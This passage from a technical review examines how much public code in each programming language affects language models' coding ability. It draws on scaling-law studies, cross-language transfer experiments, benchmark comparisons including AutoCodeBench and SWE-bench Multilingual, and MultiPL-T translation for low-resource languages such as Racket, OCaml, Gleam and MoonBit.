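Java is the second most predictable language of the five and has by far the lowest scores. Python is the least predictable and scores almost as well as JavaScript.

A model can have a lower loss in one language without being better at writing correct programs in it, partly because loss is averaged over tokens and some languages have many tokens that are easy to guess. Suppose a function takes 20 tokens in Python and 60 in Java, which needs more brackets and type declarations. In both versions, ten tokens contain the real decisions and have a loss of 0.5 each, and the rest have a loss of zero. The average loss is 0.25 in Python and 0.08 in Java, but the total is 5 in both, so the model has the same chance of writing the reference program exactly,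 $e^{-5}$ or about 0.7%.

Loss is more useful for comparing models within one language. Larger models had lower loss, and their pass@1 was higher in every language in the table. But ranking languages by irreducible loss is little help in predicting where a coding assistant will be most reliable.

### Which languages help each other

Yang and colleagues next tested whether training on code in one language helps a model with another. They trained each model on 128 billion tokens. The baseline models trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of a single language. The mixed models trained on those tokens once, then on 64 billion tokens of a second language in place of the repeat. The team then compared the models' losses on held-out code in the first language.

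They call the difference the synergy gain and define it as

$$\Delta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \ell_{ii},$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss in language *i* after training on languages *i* and *j*, and $\ell_{ii}$ is the loss after training on language *i* twice. They say that a positive value means improvement, but lower loss is better, so the formula gives a negative value whenever the second language helps. The gains they report have the opposite sign, which means they subtracted the other way round.

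The losses in their table also appear under the wrong column headings. The table gives Java a loss of 0.794 on its own code and 0.807 with C#, while the text gives 0.903 and 0.718. The losses match both the text and the percentages printed beside them when the columns are read in the order Python, TypeScript, Rust, Java, Go, JavaScript, C#, so the figures below follow that order.

| Language tested | Loss, own code twice | Best partner | Loss with that partner | Improvement |
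|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.903 | C# | 0.718 | 20.6% |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python | 0.513 | 5.5% |
| Go | 0.433 | Python | 0.412 | 4.8% |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript | 0.379 | 4.2% |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python | 0.512 | 4.2% |
| C# | 0.346 | Python | 0.333 | 3.8% |
| Python | 0.753 | Java | 0.743 | 1.4% |

Results improved for six of the seven languages when paired in training with any of the others. Python improved only when paired with Java and did slightly worse with the other five. The largest drop was 2.7%, with Rust.

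Yang and colleagues conclude that languages with similar syntax help each other most, and give Java and C# as the main example. The corrected table only weakly supports this conclusion. Four languages gained most from Python, including JavaScript and TypeScript, even though those two are closely related. Java gained 20.6% from C#, but C# gained only 1.9% from Java, about half of what it gained from Python.

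The Java result may also have a simpler explanation, which is a fault in the Java data or the Java baseline. Java had the highest loss of any language when trained alone, above even Python, although it had been among the most predictable languages in the single-language runs. It also improved with every language it was paired with, and its MultiPL-E scores were unusually low. Without Java, the largest improvement is 5.5%. The matrix comes from 28 models, one for each combination, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

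Yang and colleagues used a parallel corpus, in which the same programs appear in several languages. This helps in comparing languages because the content stays constant, but it can inflate estimates of transfer. If a Java program in the held-out set has a Python version in the training data, the mixed model has already been trained on its logic. Public repositories contain few such parallel programs, so a model trained on ordinary GitHub code might gain less from mixing languages.

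The team also used the parallel corpus to test whether models benefit from seeing each program and its translation in the same document. Every pair included Python, but after this training, models were also better at translating between languages they had never seen paired, such as Java and Go. The effect on writing new code was less clear. At 7 billion parameters, the average MultiPL-E score rose from 32.5% to 33.8%, but only because Java rose from 14.6% to 32.3%. The average for the other languages fell by almost three points, with Python falling from 34.2% to 26.2% and C# from 37.3% to 32.9%.

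Other studies of transfer have also had mixed results. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes models that predict a number about a program rather than write programs. Each was trained on 482,000 examples, with 15,000 each in Go, Haskell and Rust and the rest in two, four or six other languages. The number of other languages made little difference to how well the models did on Go, Haskell and Rust, and variety in the problems helped more than variety in syntax. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that models often write worse code in one language when shown examples in another than when shown none. But *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) reports a substantial gain for Go after fine-tuning a model on one language after another, in order of their similarity.

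Knowledge of how to solve problems seems to carry over between programming languages better than knowledge specific to one language, such as Rust's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A laboratory that can afford a certain number of training tokens has to decide how many to give each language. Yang and colleagues extend their formula for this purpose by adding the proportions *p* of the languages in the mix:

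$$L(N,D;p) = A\,N^{-\alpha_N(p)} + B\,D_x^{-\alpha_D(p)} + L_\infty(p)$$

Each exponent, and the irreducible loss, is now an average of the single-language values, weighted by the proportions. $D_x$ is the effective amount of data, which counts the help that languages give each other:

$$D_x = D_{all}\left(1 + \gamma \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, \tau_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D_{all}$ is the total number of tokens, $\tau_{ij}$ is the transfer between languages *i* and *j*, taken from the two-language experiments, and $\gamma$ scales the overall effect of transfer. For a corpus in one language, the sum is zero. With seven equal shares, the products $p_i p_j$ add up to 42/49, or about 0.86. If $\gamma\tau_{ij}$ were 0.1 for every pair, an illustrative value, the corpus would count as 8.6% larger than it is. With the exponent of 0.6859, this would lower the data term by about 5%, which is useful but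 much less than the effect of ten times as much code.

The formula's last term, $L_\infty(p)$, is a problem. It falls whenever the mix shifts toward C#, because C# has the lowest irreducible loss, but training on more C# does not make Python programs any more predictable. A laboratory that cares about all seven languages should use the same weights for the irreducible loss whatever mix it trains on.

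To test their approach, Yang and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion tokens of educational web text. One model got 50 billion tokens of each programming language. For the other, the team chose each language's share using the scaling laws and the transfer results. They gave more to Python, similar amounts to closely related languages, and less to languages that models learn quickly, such as Go and Rust. The second model did better on average on both MultiPL-E and code translation, and was not much worse in any language.

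This evidence is modest because it comes from one pair of small models and the translation score was BLEU, which measures textual overlap with a reference. Chen and colleagues had found that kind of measure unreliable for code. Yang and colleagues describe equal shares as standard practice, but public corpora are far from equal, and StarCoder2 trained on 16 times as much Python as Rust. A model given equal amounts of both, or only somewhat less Rust, gets far more Rust than it would from a corpus like StarCoder2's. To find out whether guided shares improve on current practice, a laboratory would need to compare them with the proportions it already uses, as Orlanski and colleagues did with their natural mix.

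### How much code a model needs

Scaling laws can also show whether a given amount of compute is better used for a larger model or more data. For prose, a common rule from earlier work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. In a paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Luo and colleagues estimated the best ratio for code. They trained models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens from public GitHub repositories, and measured the loss on 6.3 million tokens of private, professionally written code that the models could not have seen in training.

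According to the fitted formula, the best ratio for a large training run was about 150 tokens per parameter. The team checked this by training three more models with roughly the same amount of compute.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

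The prediction was correct, but using the rule for prose raised the loss by only 1.2%. The practical benefit is that the model with 150 tokens per parameter is about a third of the size of the one with 20, so it takes much less compute to run.

Luo and colleagues think the reason is that code is repetitive. A model soon learns the common patterns, and after that it needs a great deal of code to encounter anything new. They suggest adding code that is more complex instead of just adding more code.

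The best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the size of the training run, so a larger model needs even more tokens per parameter. At 150 tokens per parameter, a model with 15 billion parameters would need 2.25 trillion tokens of code. The StarCoder2 model of that size trained on 913 billion tokens, not all of them code. By this measure, all the code that BigCode considered usable was too little for a medium-sized model, and any single language makes up only a fraction of that code. Developers who want a larger model therefore have to add other material or repeat the code they have.

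Prose is the obvious data to add to code because there is so much of it. Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with a mix of 70% code and 30% prose, and again with 30% code and 70% prose. They compared models trained on the same amount of code, so the models trained on a mix had more text in total. At 0.94 billion parameters, the models trained on code alone still had the lowest loss at every amount of code.

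According to the fitted formulas, prose helps when both the model and the supply of code are small. The clearest example is a model with 32 million parameters, where the mix with 30% prose stays ahead up to nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. But the smallest models the team trained had 200 million parameters, so this result is an extrapolation. The experiment also measured only how well a model predicts code. A coding assistant needs prose to understand requests in English, even if the prose makes it worse at predicting code.

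### Repeating scarce code

Orlanski and colleagues repeated a language's code at most four times in training because they feared that the model would memorise the files. A study from Apple suggests that this limit was cautious. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models, with 101 to 805 million parameters, on mixtures of a small dataset and an unlimited supply of English web text. The small dataset was German, French or Swahili text, mathematical web pages, or another specialised collection, but never code.

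The number of times that training repeats the small dataset is

$$r = \frac{h \cdot D_{total}}{D_{target}},$$

where *h* is its share of the mix, $D_{total}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{target}$ is the number of different tokens in the small dataset. Earlier work had found that a model trained on a single dataset could go over it about four times with little loss of value. In the mixtures, the best number of repeats rose to between 15 and 20 in the longest runs. Fresh English text seems to keep the model from memorising the rest. Larger models started to memorise sooner, so their best number of repeats was lower, but they still reached a lower loss than small models did.

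If code behaves in the same way, it may be possible to improve a rare language without reducing performance in the common ones much. For a language with 100 million tokens of public code, fifteen passes would use 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.15% of a training run of 1 trillion tokens. Performance in Java, Python and C++ fell in the BabelCode experiment because its approach divided the budget as equally as possible, which removed a large part of their data.

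The BabelCode results offer some evidence about repeating code during training. With limits of one, two, three and four passes over the same code, the largest model solved 14.6%, 16.0%, 21.3% and 20.3% of the Haskell problems, and 33.8%, 35.9%, 40.0% and 39.1% of the Julia problems. Three passes were clearly better than one, and a fourth gave no further gain. Three is well short of 15, but the models were at least five times larger than Apple's, and each figure comes from a single run.

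Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating a small, carefully selected dataset with using a larger one of lower average quality. They ranked web documents by quality and trained models on the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, mixed with ordinary text. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%. If the same holds for a language like Haskell, it would be better to include files that a strict quality filter rejects than to repeat the best files more often.

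## Why some languages with little public code still score well

Training on more code in a language makes a model better at that language, but models do not always score higher in languages with more public code. The Stack v2 has about 50 times as much JavaScript as R and about 10 times as much Python. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu et al., 2025) tested Claude Opus 4, then one of the strongest models, on problems in 20 languages. The model solved 52.5% of the R problems, 40.3% of the Python problems and 38.6% of the JavaScript problems.

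Either models need much less R code than one would expect, or the R problems were easier. Most benchmarks use different problems for each language, so it is hard to tell which.

### The same problems in 19 languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) avoided this difficulty by translating two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, into 18 other languages. Each language has its own translator, about 200 lines long, which converts the function's first line, the description, the examples, the types and the hidden tests. The translators can stay simple because they don't have to convert the solution, which the model writes.

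One HumanEval problem asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive number in a list, and a test expects the answer `(None, 1)`. In Rust the expected answer becomes `(None, Some(1))`, because Rust marks values that may be missing. In JavaScript, which has no tuples (fixed groups of values), it becomes an array. The wording of problem descriptions also changes, so a "dictionary" in Python becomes a "hash" in Perl, and "return True" becomes "return 1".

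Cassano and colleagues tested three models. The strongest, a 2022 version of Codex, solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python, and its scores in JavaScript, TypeScript, C++ and Scala were not significantly different. They sorted the languages into four classes by GitHub activity and by rank in the TIOBE index, a popularity table. All three models did best in the most common class, so frequency mattered. But Lua, with 0.2% of GitHub activity, was Codex's ninth-best language. OpenAI did not disclose how much Lua was in that model's training data.

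Cassano and colleagues also tested whether type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns, make a language easier for a model. Languages with and without them scored about the same. When the researchers replaced every type in the TypeScript problems with `any`, which allows any value, Codex's score fell by 2.5 points. Removing the annotations from the Python problems did not change its score. The researchers suggest that precise types help where programmers normally write them, because the prompt then resembles the good code in the training data.

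MultiPL-E translates the same problems into each language, but the scores are still not perfectly comparable, so a gap of two or three points between languages means very little. Perl functions do not name their arguments, so the Perl translator adds lines that do. Without those lines, Codex scored 8 points lower. A different comment style raised its Racket score by 1.9 points and lowered its PHP score by 3.1. MultiPL-E also leaves out up to five problems whose types some languages cannot express. The problems were first written in Python, and scores in Java were low on those that use tuples, which Java does not have natively.

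### The Elixir claim

Elixir is a language for servers that handle many connections at once. In Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (February 2026), its creator, José Valim, argued that it suits AI models unusually well. His main evidence is Tencent's AutoCodeBench benchmark. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of its Elixir problems, compared with 74.9% for C# and 72.5% for Kotlin, and 97.5% of the Elixir problems were solved by at least one of the 30-odd models tested.

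Valim reports the figures correctly, but whether they measure skill in Elixir depends on how Chou and colleagues made the problems. They took snippets from a subset of The Stack v2 and had DeepSeek-V3, an open model, turn each into a complete solution with test inputs. They ran the solution to record the right outputs, then had the model write a problem to match. They did this in six languages, including Python, Java and Go. For the other 14, they thought the code was too scarce and too uniform, so they translated leftover problems from the first six. They translated the Elixir problems from Python, so these are Python exercises in Elixir syntax rather than tasks that involve building concurrent servers, which is what Elixir programmers mostly do.

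Chou and colleagues then filtered the problems by difficulty. They had a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times, and discarded those it solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems. The filter's effect depends heavily on how well the smaller model writes the language. If it solves an easy problem on 95% of attempts, the chance that it solves it all ten times is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. At 80% per attempt, the chance is only 11%.

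That alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 problems, half of them easy, exist in both Python and Elixir, and the filter model has the two success rates just given on the easy ones. The tested model is better at Python on both the easy and the hard problems. All the figures are invented.

| | Python | Elixir |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems left after the filter | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Easy problems the model solves | 18 (90%) | 36 (80%) |
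| Hard problems left after the filter | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hard problems the model solves | 20 (40%) | 18 (36%) |
| Score | 38 of 70 (54%) | 54 of 95 (57%) |

Without the filter, the model would have scored 65% in Python and 58% in Elixir. McEval, an earlier benchmark of about 2,000 problems, also uses different problems for each language, so its rankings carry a similar risk.

Chou and colleagues suspect that their filter did something like this in languages with little code, and artem raised the same objection on the Elixir forum. Valim does not mention it. But the scores of a much weaker model suggest that the filter is only part of the explanation. The table gives pass@1 in percent. The last column covers AutoCodeBench-Lite, a subset described below.

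| Language | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | Claude Opus 4, Lite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir | 80.3 | 47.5 | 65.6 |
| C# | 74.9 | 44.2 | 82.5 |
| Kotlin | 72.5 | 45.5 | 71.4 |
| Racket | 68.9 | 15.3 | 77.4 |
| Java | 55.9 | 19.7 | 64.8 |
| Python | 40.3 | 18.9 | 56.9 |
| Rust | 38.7 | 6.0 | 67.5 |
| PHP | 28.1 | 10.6 | 45.0 |

Racket's high score seems to come from weak filtering. Small models can hardly write Racket, so the filter left in easy problems that a strong model could solve. Elixir needs a different explanation, because the small model did well there too. It is hard to believe that a 6.7-billion-parameter model is really two and a half times as good at Elixir as at Python. Elixir, C# and Kotlin are the top three languages for both models, which come from different laboratories and differ greatly in strength, so the most likely cause is that those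 problems are easier or their tests more lenient. PHP's score may instead be too low. Every model failed the same 47% of its problems, and some of those may be broken.

To make AutoCodeBench-Lite, Chou and colleagues dropped the problems that models had solved fewer than twice and kept about 1,500 of the hardest remaining ones. On this subset, Elixir falls to ninth place for Claude Opus 4. Models had between them solved 193 of the 198 Elixir problems, but only 61 entered the subset, mostly because so many models had solved the rest. Dropping the problems that most models solve would also lower the rank of a language in which models are truly good, so Elixir's fall does not refute Valim. A fair test would give a model the same problems in Elixir and in Python, but the original MultiPL-E did not cover Elixir.

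### Fixing bugs in real projects

Other benchmarks take their tasks from real software projects. Typically a coding agent receives a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or a request, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. A project is usually written in one main language, so the tasks cannot be the same across languages.

Python was far ahead in early results. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 44.6% of the Python issues in one set-up, against 14.1% for Java, 5.8% for Go, 5.4% for Rust and 2.0% for JavaScript. The amount of public code cannot explain JavaScript's low score, because there is more public JavaScript than Python. The agents' software may explain some of it. Kabir Khandpur, who developed the benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, points out that many agent frameworks had Python support written into them, and some used tools that could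 read only Python to find the code to edit.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of that benchmark's 300 tasks in nine other languages, against 63% on a comparable Python set. It did best in Rust, at 58%, and worst in C and C++, at 29%. Khandpur warns that the tasks may be harder in some languages. Results varied at least as much by project. The model resolved all five issues from one Rust project, the command shell nushell, but only two of seven from another, the Python code checker ruff. Scores are now close to the maximum. LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% in November 2026, which leaves about ten failures across all nine languages.

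Models still score differently across languages on harder tests from 2026, and Python is no longer reliably first. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed 2,324 functions from 58 projects and had models write them again. Given related code from the same project, GPT-5.4 wrote a fully correct function in 78.5% of C++ cases, 77.3% in JavaScript, 72.2% in Go, 65.4% in Java and 42.1% in Python. Without the related code, Java was last at 33.3% and Python scored 42.5%, so the related code nearly doubled Java's score but barely changed Python's.

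The tests may favour Java. The Java projects' own tests ran only 31% of their code on average, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more, and a model's tests may be easier to pass than a maintainer's. Java functions that compiled passed 99.6% of their tests, compared with 85.3% for Python functions that ran.

Go and Rust are a good test of the link between scores and corpus size, because StarCoder2 trained on about twice as much Go as Rust. Four more studies cover both languages. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes a trial of seven models on 60 issues in each of five languages. *LoLBench* (2026) covers 28 agents on long development tasks in large systems. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a way to train agents and reports results on SWE-bench Multilingual. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), the agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug. All scores are percentages.

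| Benchmark | Model | Python | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 31.0 | 58.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, in *SWE-Trail* | strongest trained agent | – | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| *SWE-rebench V2* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1 | 15.0 | 28.9 |
| *LoLBench*, target tests passed | average of 28 agents | 31.7 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| *Multi-SWT-Bench*, bug reports | GPT-5.6 Luna with MSWE-agent | – | 21.1 | 60.9 |
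| *Multi-SWT-Bench*, bug reports | GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | – | 47.4 | 47.8 |

Rust scores higher than Go in every row, across four different sets of tasks, which is better evidence than any single ranking against the rule that more code means a higher score. The last two rows use the same model and the same bugs, but changing the agent software (Codex is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent) cut Rust's lead from 40 points to less than one. This limits what we can conclude about the languages themselves.

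Results also depend on how the benchmark is scored. In LoLBench, Rust and C/C++ scored higher than Python when individual tests were counted. When only fully completed tasks were counted, the best agent managed 32.0% in Python and no more than 14.3% in Rust, Go, Java or C/C++. SWE-rebench V2 also reports tasks whose hidden tests expect names that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix fails.

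Small samples make scores noisy. SWE-bench Multilingual has 43 Rust tasks, and on that many tasks a model with a true success rate of 60% could score anywhere from about 45% to 75% by chance. Rust's lead over Go is too large to be explained by this noise, but most differences between languages ranked next to each other in such tables could be due to chance.

### What else could explain a good score

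Easier problems and better-suited tools account for some of these unexpectedly high scores, but probably not all. Lua scored well in 2022 when tested on the same problems as every other language.

The best-tested explanation is transfer from related languages. In the MultiPL-E study, CodeGen did almost as well in TypeScript as in JavaScript on the MBPP problems, although its developers had fine-tuned it on six languages that included JavaScript but not TypeScript. The training experiments with pairs of languages also found transfer, but the effects were smaller. Much of Elixir's syntax is based on Ruby's, so Ruby code may well help a model write Elixir, but none of these studies tested this by training a model with and without Ruby.

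A second idea is that some languages are written in a more uniform style, which leaves a model fewer ways to make mistakes. C# fits this idea, since it had the lowest irreducible loss in the scaling laws of Yang and colleagues and scores highly in AutoCodeBench. However, Cassano and colleagues found no strong correlation across 11 languages between Codex's scores and published figures for its perplexity, a measure derived from loss. Perplexity was highest in JavaScript and TypeScript, where Codex wrote some of its best programs. The perplexity figures probably came from an older version of the model, but the result still counts against the idea.

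Valim's first explanation is immutability. In Elixir, a function cannot change data held elsewhere in the program, so a model or a person can understand it from its inputs and outputs alone. This is a sensible argument about design, but he does not test it. Haskell has the same property and was among the weakest languages in the BabelCode experiment, where it was a tiny part of the natural mix. If immutability helps, it does not help enough to make up for having so little code.

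He also credits stability and documentation. Elixir has been on version 1 since 2014, so old code in the corpus still works. Its programmers can run the examples in their documentation as tests, so those examples are likely to be correct. Both claims are plausible but untested. Testing the documentation claim would require training two models on the same corpus, with the documentation removed for one of them. The nearest evidence is that Codex did worse on MultiPL-E when the team removed the worked examples from the problems. That shows the value of examples in the prompt, but it isn't direct evidence about examples in the corpus.

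Another conjecture is that less common languages score well because mostly experienced programmers write them, while Python and JavaScript corpora are full of beginners' exercises. Nobody in this literature has measured the share of beginner code by language or trained models with and without it. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted files that had never changed, but not by language. The Apple experiments with English web text suggest caution about this explanation, since a larger and more mixed selection worked better than a small, very clean one.

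The last possible explanation is post-training. A laboratory can build many graded tasks in a language that is rare in its corpus, and graded tasks are becoming plentiful. *SWE-rebench V2* provides 32,079 in 20 languages, with 21.6% in Python and 20.6% in Go. The paper did not train a model on them, and the large laboratories do not publish the languages of their own tasks, so outsiders cannot compare the number of tasks in each language with models' scores.

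*SWE-Trail* comes closest to testing this. Of its 300 training issues, nearly a third were in Python, only three were in C, and none were in Ruby. Yet C improved the most of the nine languages tested, from 56.7% with a comparison version to 68.9%. That is fewer than four extra tasks out of 30, but in general, languages with more training issues did not gain more. Agents may be learning skills that apply to any project, such as finding the right file and running the tests.

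Post-training doesn't seem necessary to explain why models score well in Elixir. Chou and colleagues also made a version of AutoCodeBench for base models, with 50 problems per language. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Base, which had no post-training, solved 52% of the Elixir problems and 24% of the Python ones.

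## Racket, OCaml, Gleam and MoonBit: teaching a model a language with little public code

Models usually don't score well in Racket and OCaml, although they can in Lua, which also has little public code. Users of Racket and OCaml can rarely fix this by collecting more code, since so little exists. They can instead have a model write new training code, train a model further on the existing code, or describe the language in the prompt. The best choice depends mostly on how much of the language the model has already seen and on the model's size.

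### Turning tested Python into Racket and OCaml

Cassano and colleagues' translation method, MultiPL-T, uses tests to find correct translations. A model that usually gets Racket wrong will occasionally get it right, and the tests can pick out those cases. The model writes the tests in Python, because it would probably get them wrong in Racket, and the team runs them against the original function. MultiPL-E's translator then converts the tests to Racket. The translator is an ordinary program, so it doesn't make a language model's mistakes.

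The team started with every Python function in The Stack and discarded most of them.

| Filter | Functions left |
|---|---|
| All Python functions | 22,311,478 |
| Has a written description | 5,359,051 |
| Passes a type checker, returns a value, uses only the standard library | 459,280 |
| No unfinished code or benchmark solutions | 432,361 |
| At least one working test | 157,767 |
| Tests run at least 90% of the function's lines | 133,168 |

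StarCoder wrote five sets of tests for each function, and the team kept the tests that passed. This also helped remove functions with wrong descriptions. One function was described as counting the letter X, but its code counted Y. Some of the generated tests matched the description and others matched the code, so fewer passed, and the function was less likely to reach 90% coverage.

OCaml and other typed languages need one more step. Suppose one Python test calls a function with `None` and another calls it with `"y"`. Python accepts both, but in OCaml the argument must have a single type. The software infers from the tests that the argument is an optional string, and writes the second value as `Some "y"`.

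StarCoderBase then wrote 50 translations of each function, or 100 for OCaml, where it failed more often. The prompt contained the description, the first line of the function in the new language and the original Python code in a comment. In a trial on 1,000 functions, including the Python code raised the share with at least one correct translation from 34.7% to 56.8% for Racket, and from 51.4% to 68.5% for Lua. For OCaml, the share fell slightly, from 26.1% to 23.9%. Cassano and colleagues suspect that the Python code misled the model in this case because OCaml resembles Python less.

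The team kept every translation that passed all its tests, then removed near-copies. For Lua, this cut 1.4 million functions to 48,194. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 17.1% after 12 hours of training on the full set and 17.3% after less than half an hour on the reduced one. The datasets for the other four languages range from 37,592 functions (R) to 45,000 (Julia). Producing all five datasets took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, far more than the fine-tuning, but anyone can now reuse them.

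### What the translated functions add

Fine-tuning on these functions raised scores in all five languages. The table gives pass@1 on MultiPL-E, in percent, for two of the models.

| Language | StarCoderBase, 15 billion parameters | After fine-tuning | Code Llama, 70 billion parameters | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Racket | 11.8 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
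| R | 10.2 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| Julia | 21.1 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Lua | 26.6 | 31.0 | 41.7 | 44.9 |

StarCoderBase's OCaml score nearly tripled, and its Julia and Lua scores rose above its Python score of 30.6%. Code Llama also improved, even though a model about a fifth of its size wrote the translations. Cassano and colleagues tested each model after every pass over the data and reported the best result, which inflates the scores slightly, but not enough to explain the gains in OCaml and Racket.

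More training on existing code helped far less. The team trained the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase on three more passes over The Stack's Lua, OCaml and Scheme. OCaml and Racket scores barely rose, and the Lua score fell. They used Scheme, from which Racket descends, in place of Racket because The Stack's Racket section had mistakenly left out the usual Racket file extension and was mostly documentation. Some of StarCoderBase's weakness in Racket may therefore come from this error rather than from a shortage of code.

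Cassano and colleagues think the translations help because they are new to the model, which had already trained on the rest of the data several times. A control experiment supports this. When they fine-tuned the small model on the 133,000 Python functions they had started from, its Python score went from 15.1% to 15.0%. Those functions had the same format as the translations, a description followed by a short function, so the gains in other languages probably don't come from practice with the benchmark's format.

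The tests were also essential. Fine-tuning on Racket translations without them left the 15-billion-parameter model at 11.6%, about where it started, compared with 21.0% with them. Having a model invent its own training examples, a common shortcut, fails for the same reason. When StarCoderBase was given five handwritten Racket functions and asked to write five more, four of the new ones had bugs, including two that called helper functions that did not exist.

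MultiPL-T's training examples are all self-contained functions, so fine-tuning on them may make a model worse at other kinds of code. To test this, Cassano and colleagues wrote 14 new problems that involve custom types, helper functions and outside libraries. After fine-tuning, the larger StarCoderBase model's score rose from 28.4% to 41.3% on the Racket versions but fell from 50.6% to 42.9% on the OCaml ones. One problem is worth about seven points, so the fall may mean little. The researchers suggest mixing ordinary code into the training data to prevent such drops.

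To check whether the Racket still looked like Python, two graders who had taught Racket marked the small model's solutions to 35 problems, without knowing which version had written them. The average mark fell from 13.4 to 12.8 out of 15 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model more often nested `if` expressions where a Racket programmer would use `cond`, and more often used loops where recursion would do. The drop is small given that fine-tuning more than doubled the number of correct programs.

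### Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt

A user who lacks the resources for fine-tuning can put a few solved problems in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) compares this with fine-tuning on the R and Racket functions from MultiPL-T. It also tests a prompt with rules for converting Python constructs into the target language. The table gives pass@1 in percent for three sizes of DeepSeek Coder.

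| Parameters and language | No help | Conversion rules | Two solved problems | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, R | 13.9 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| 1 billion, Racket | 7.0 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| 7 billion, R | 29.6 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| 7 billion, Racket | 20.4 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| 33 billion, R | 30.2 | 33.6 | 38.3 | 25.3 |
| 33 billion, Racket | 32.5 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 28.0 |

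Fine-tuning helped the smallest model a lot, but the prompts barely did. The largest model improved with every prompt and got worse when fine-tuned. GitHub Copilot, which users cannot fine-tune, raised its score in R from 32.7% to 41.1% when the prompt included two solved problems.

Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that 40,000 functions are too few to update a large model properly. But Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder on the same Racket functions, and its score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%. Code Llama, which is twice that size, also improved. A more likely explanation is that Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned base models, while Giagnorio and colleagues used instruct models, which the developer has already post-trained to follow instructions. Further training on a narrow dataset can undo some of that post-training. The large instruct model could lose more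 this way because it already solved 32.5% of the Racket problems before fine-tuning. The two groups also used different training settings, so this explanation is only an inference.

Users can also give a model tools or let it look things up. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) compares four such aids and reports that tool calling, in which the model runs other software, helped low-resource languages more than high-resource ones. Retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt, helped high-resource languages more, as did agents. The paper suggests this is because models know those languages better. A page of documentation can help a model that already knows Python well, but it would not be enough to teach the model Racket.

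### Gleam and MoonBit

MultiPL-T needs a model that can already write some correct code in the target language. Cassano and colleagues doubted that it would work for a no-resource language, because there would be few correct translations to keep. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) studies two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam is a functional language for concurrent systems, and its first stable version came out in March 2024. MoonBit is a language for cloud and edge computing, and its compiler came out in December 2024. Both are public, but the team chose them to stand in for the private languages that some companies use internally, which commercial assistants don't support.

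They needed the same problems in every language, so they translated HumanEval and MBPP into Gleam and MoonBit. For a harder test, McEval-Hard, they collected the difficult problems from all 40 languages in McEval, removed duplicates and problems tied to one language, and translated the remaining 227 into nine languages. The work took about 340 hours, and Gleam's creator checked 50 of the translations. The table gives pass@1 on McEval-Hard and the number of GitHub repositories for each language in July 2025.

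| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
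| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

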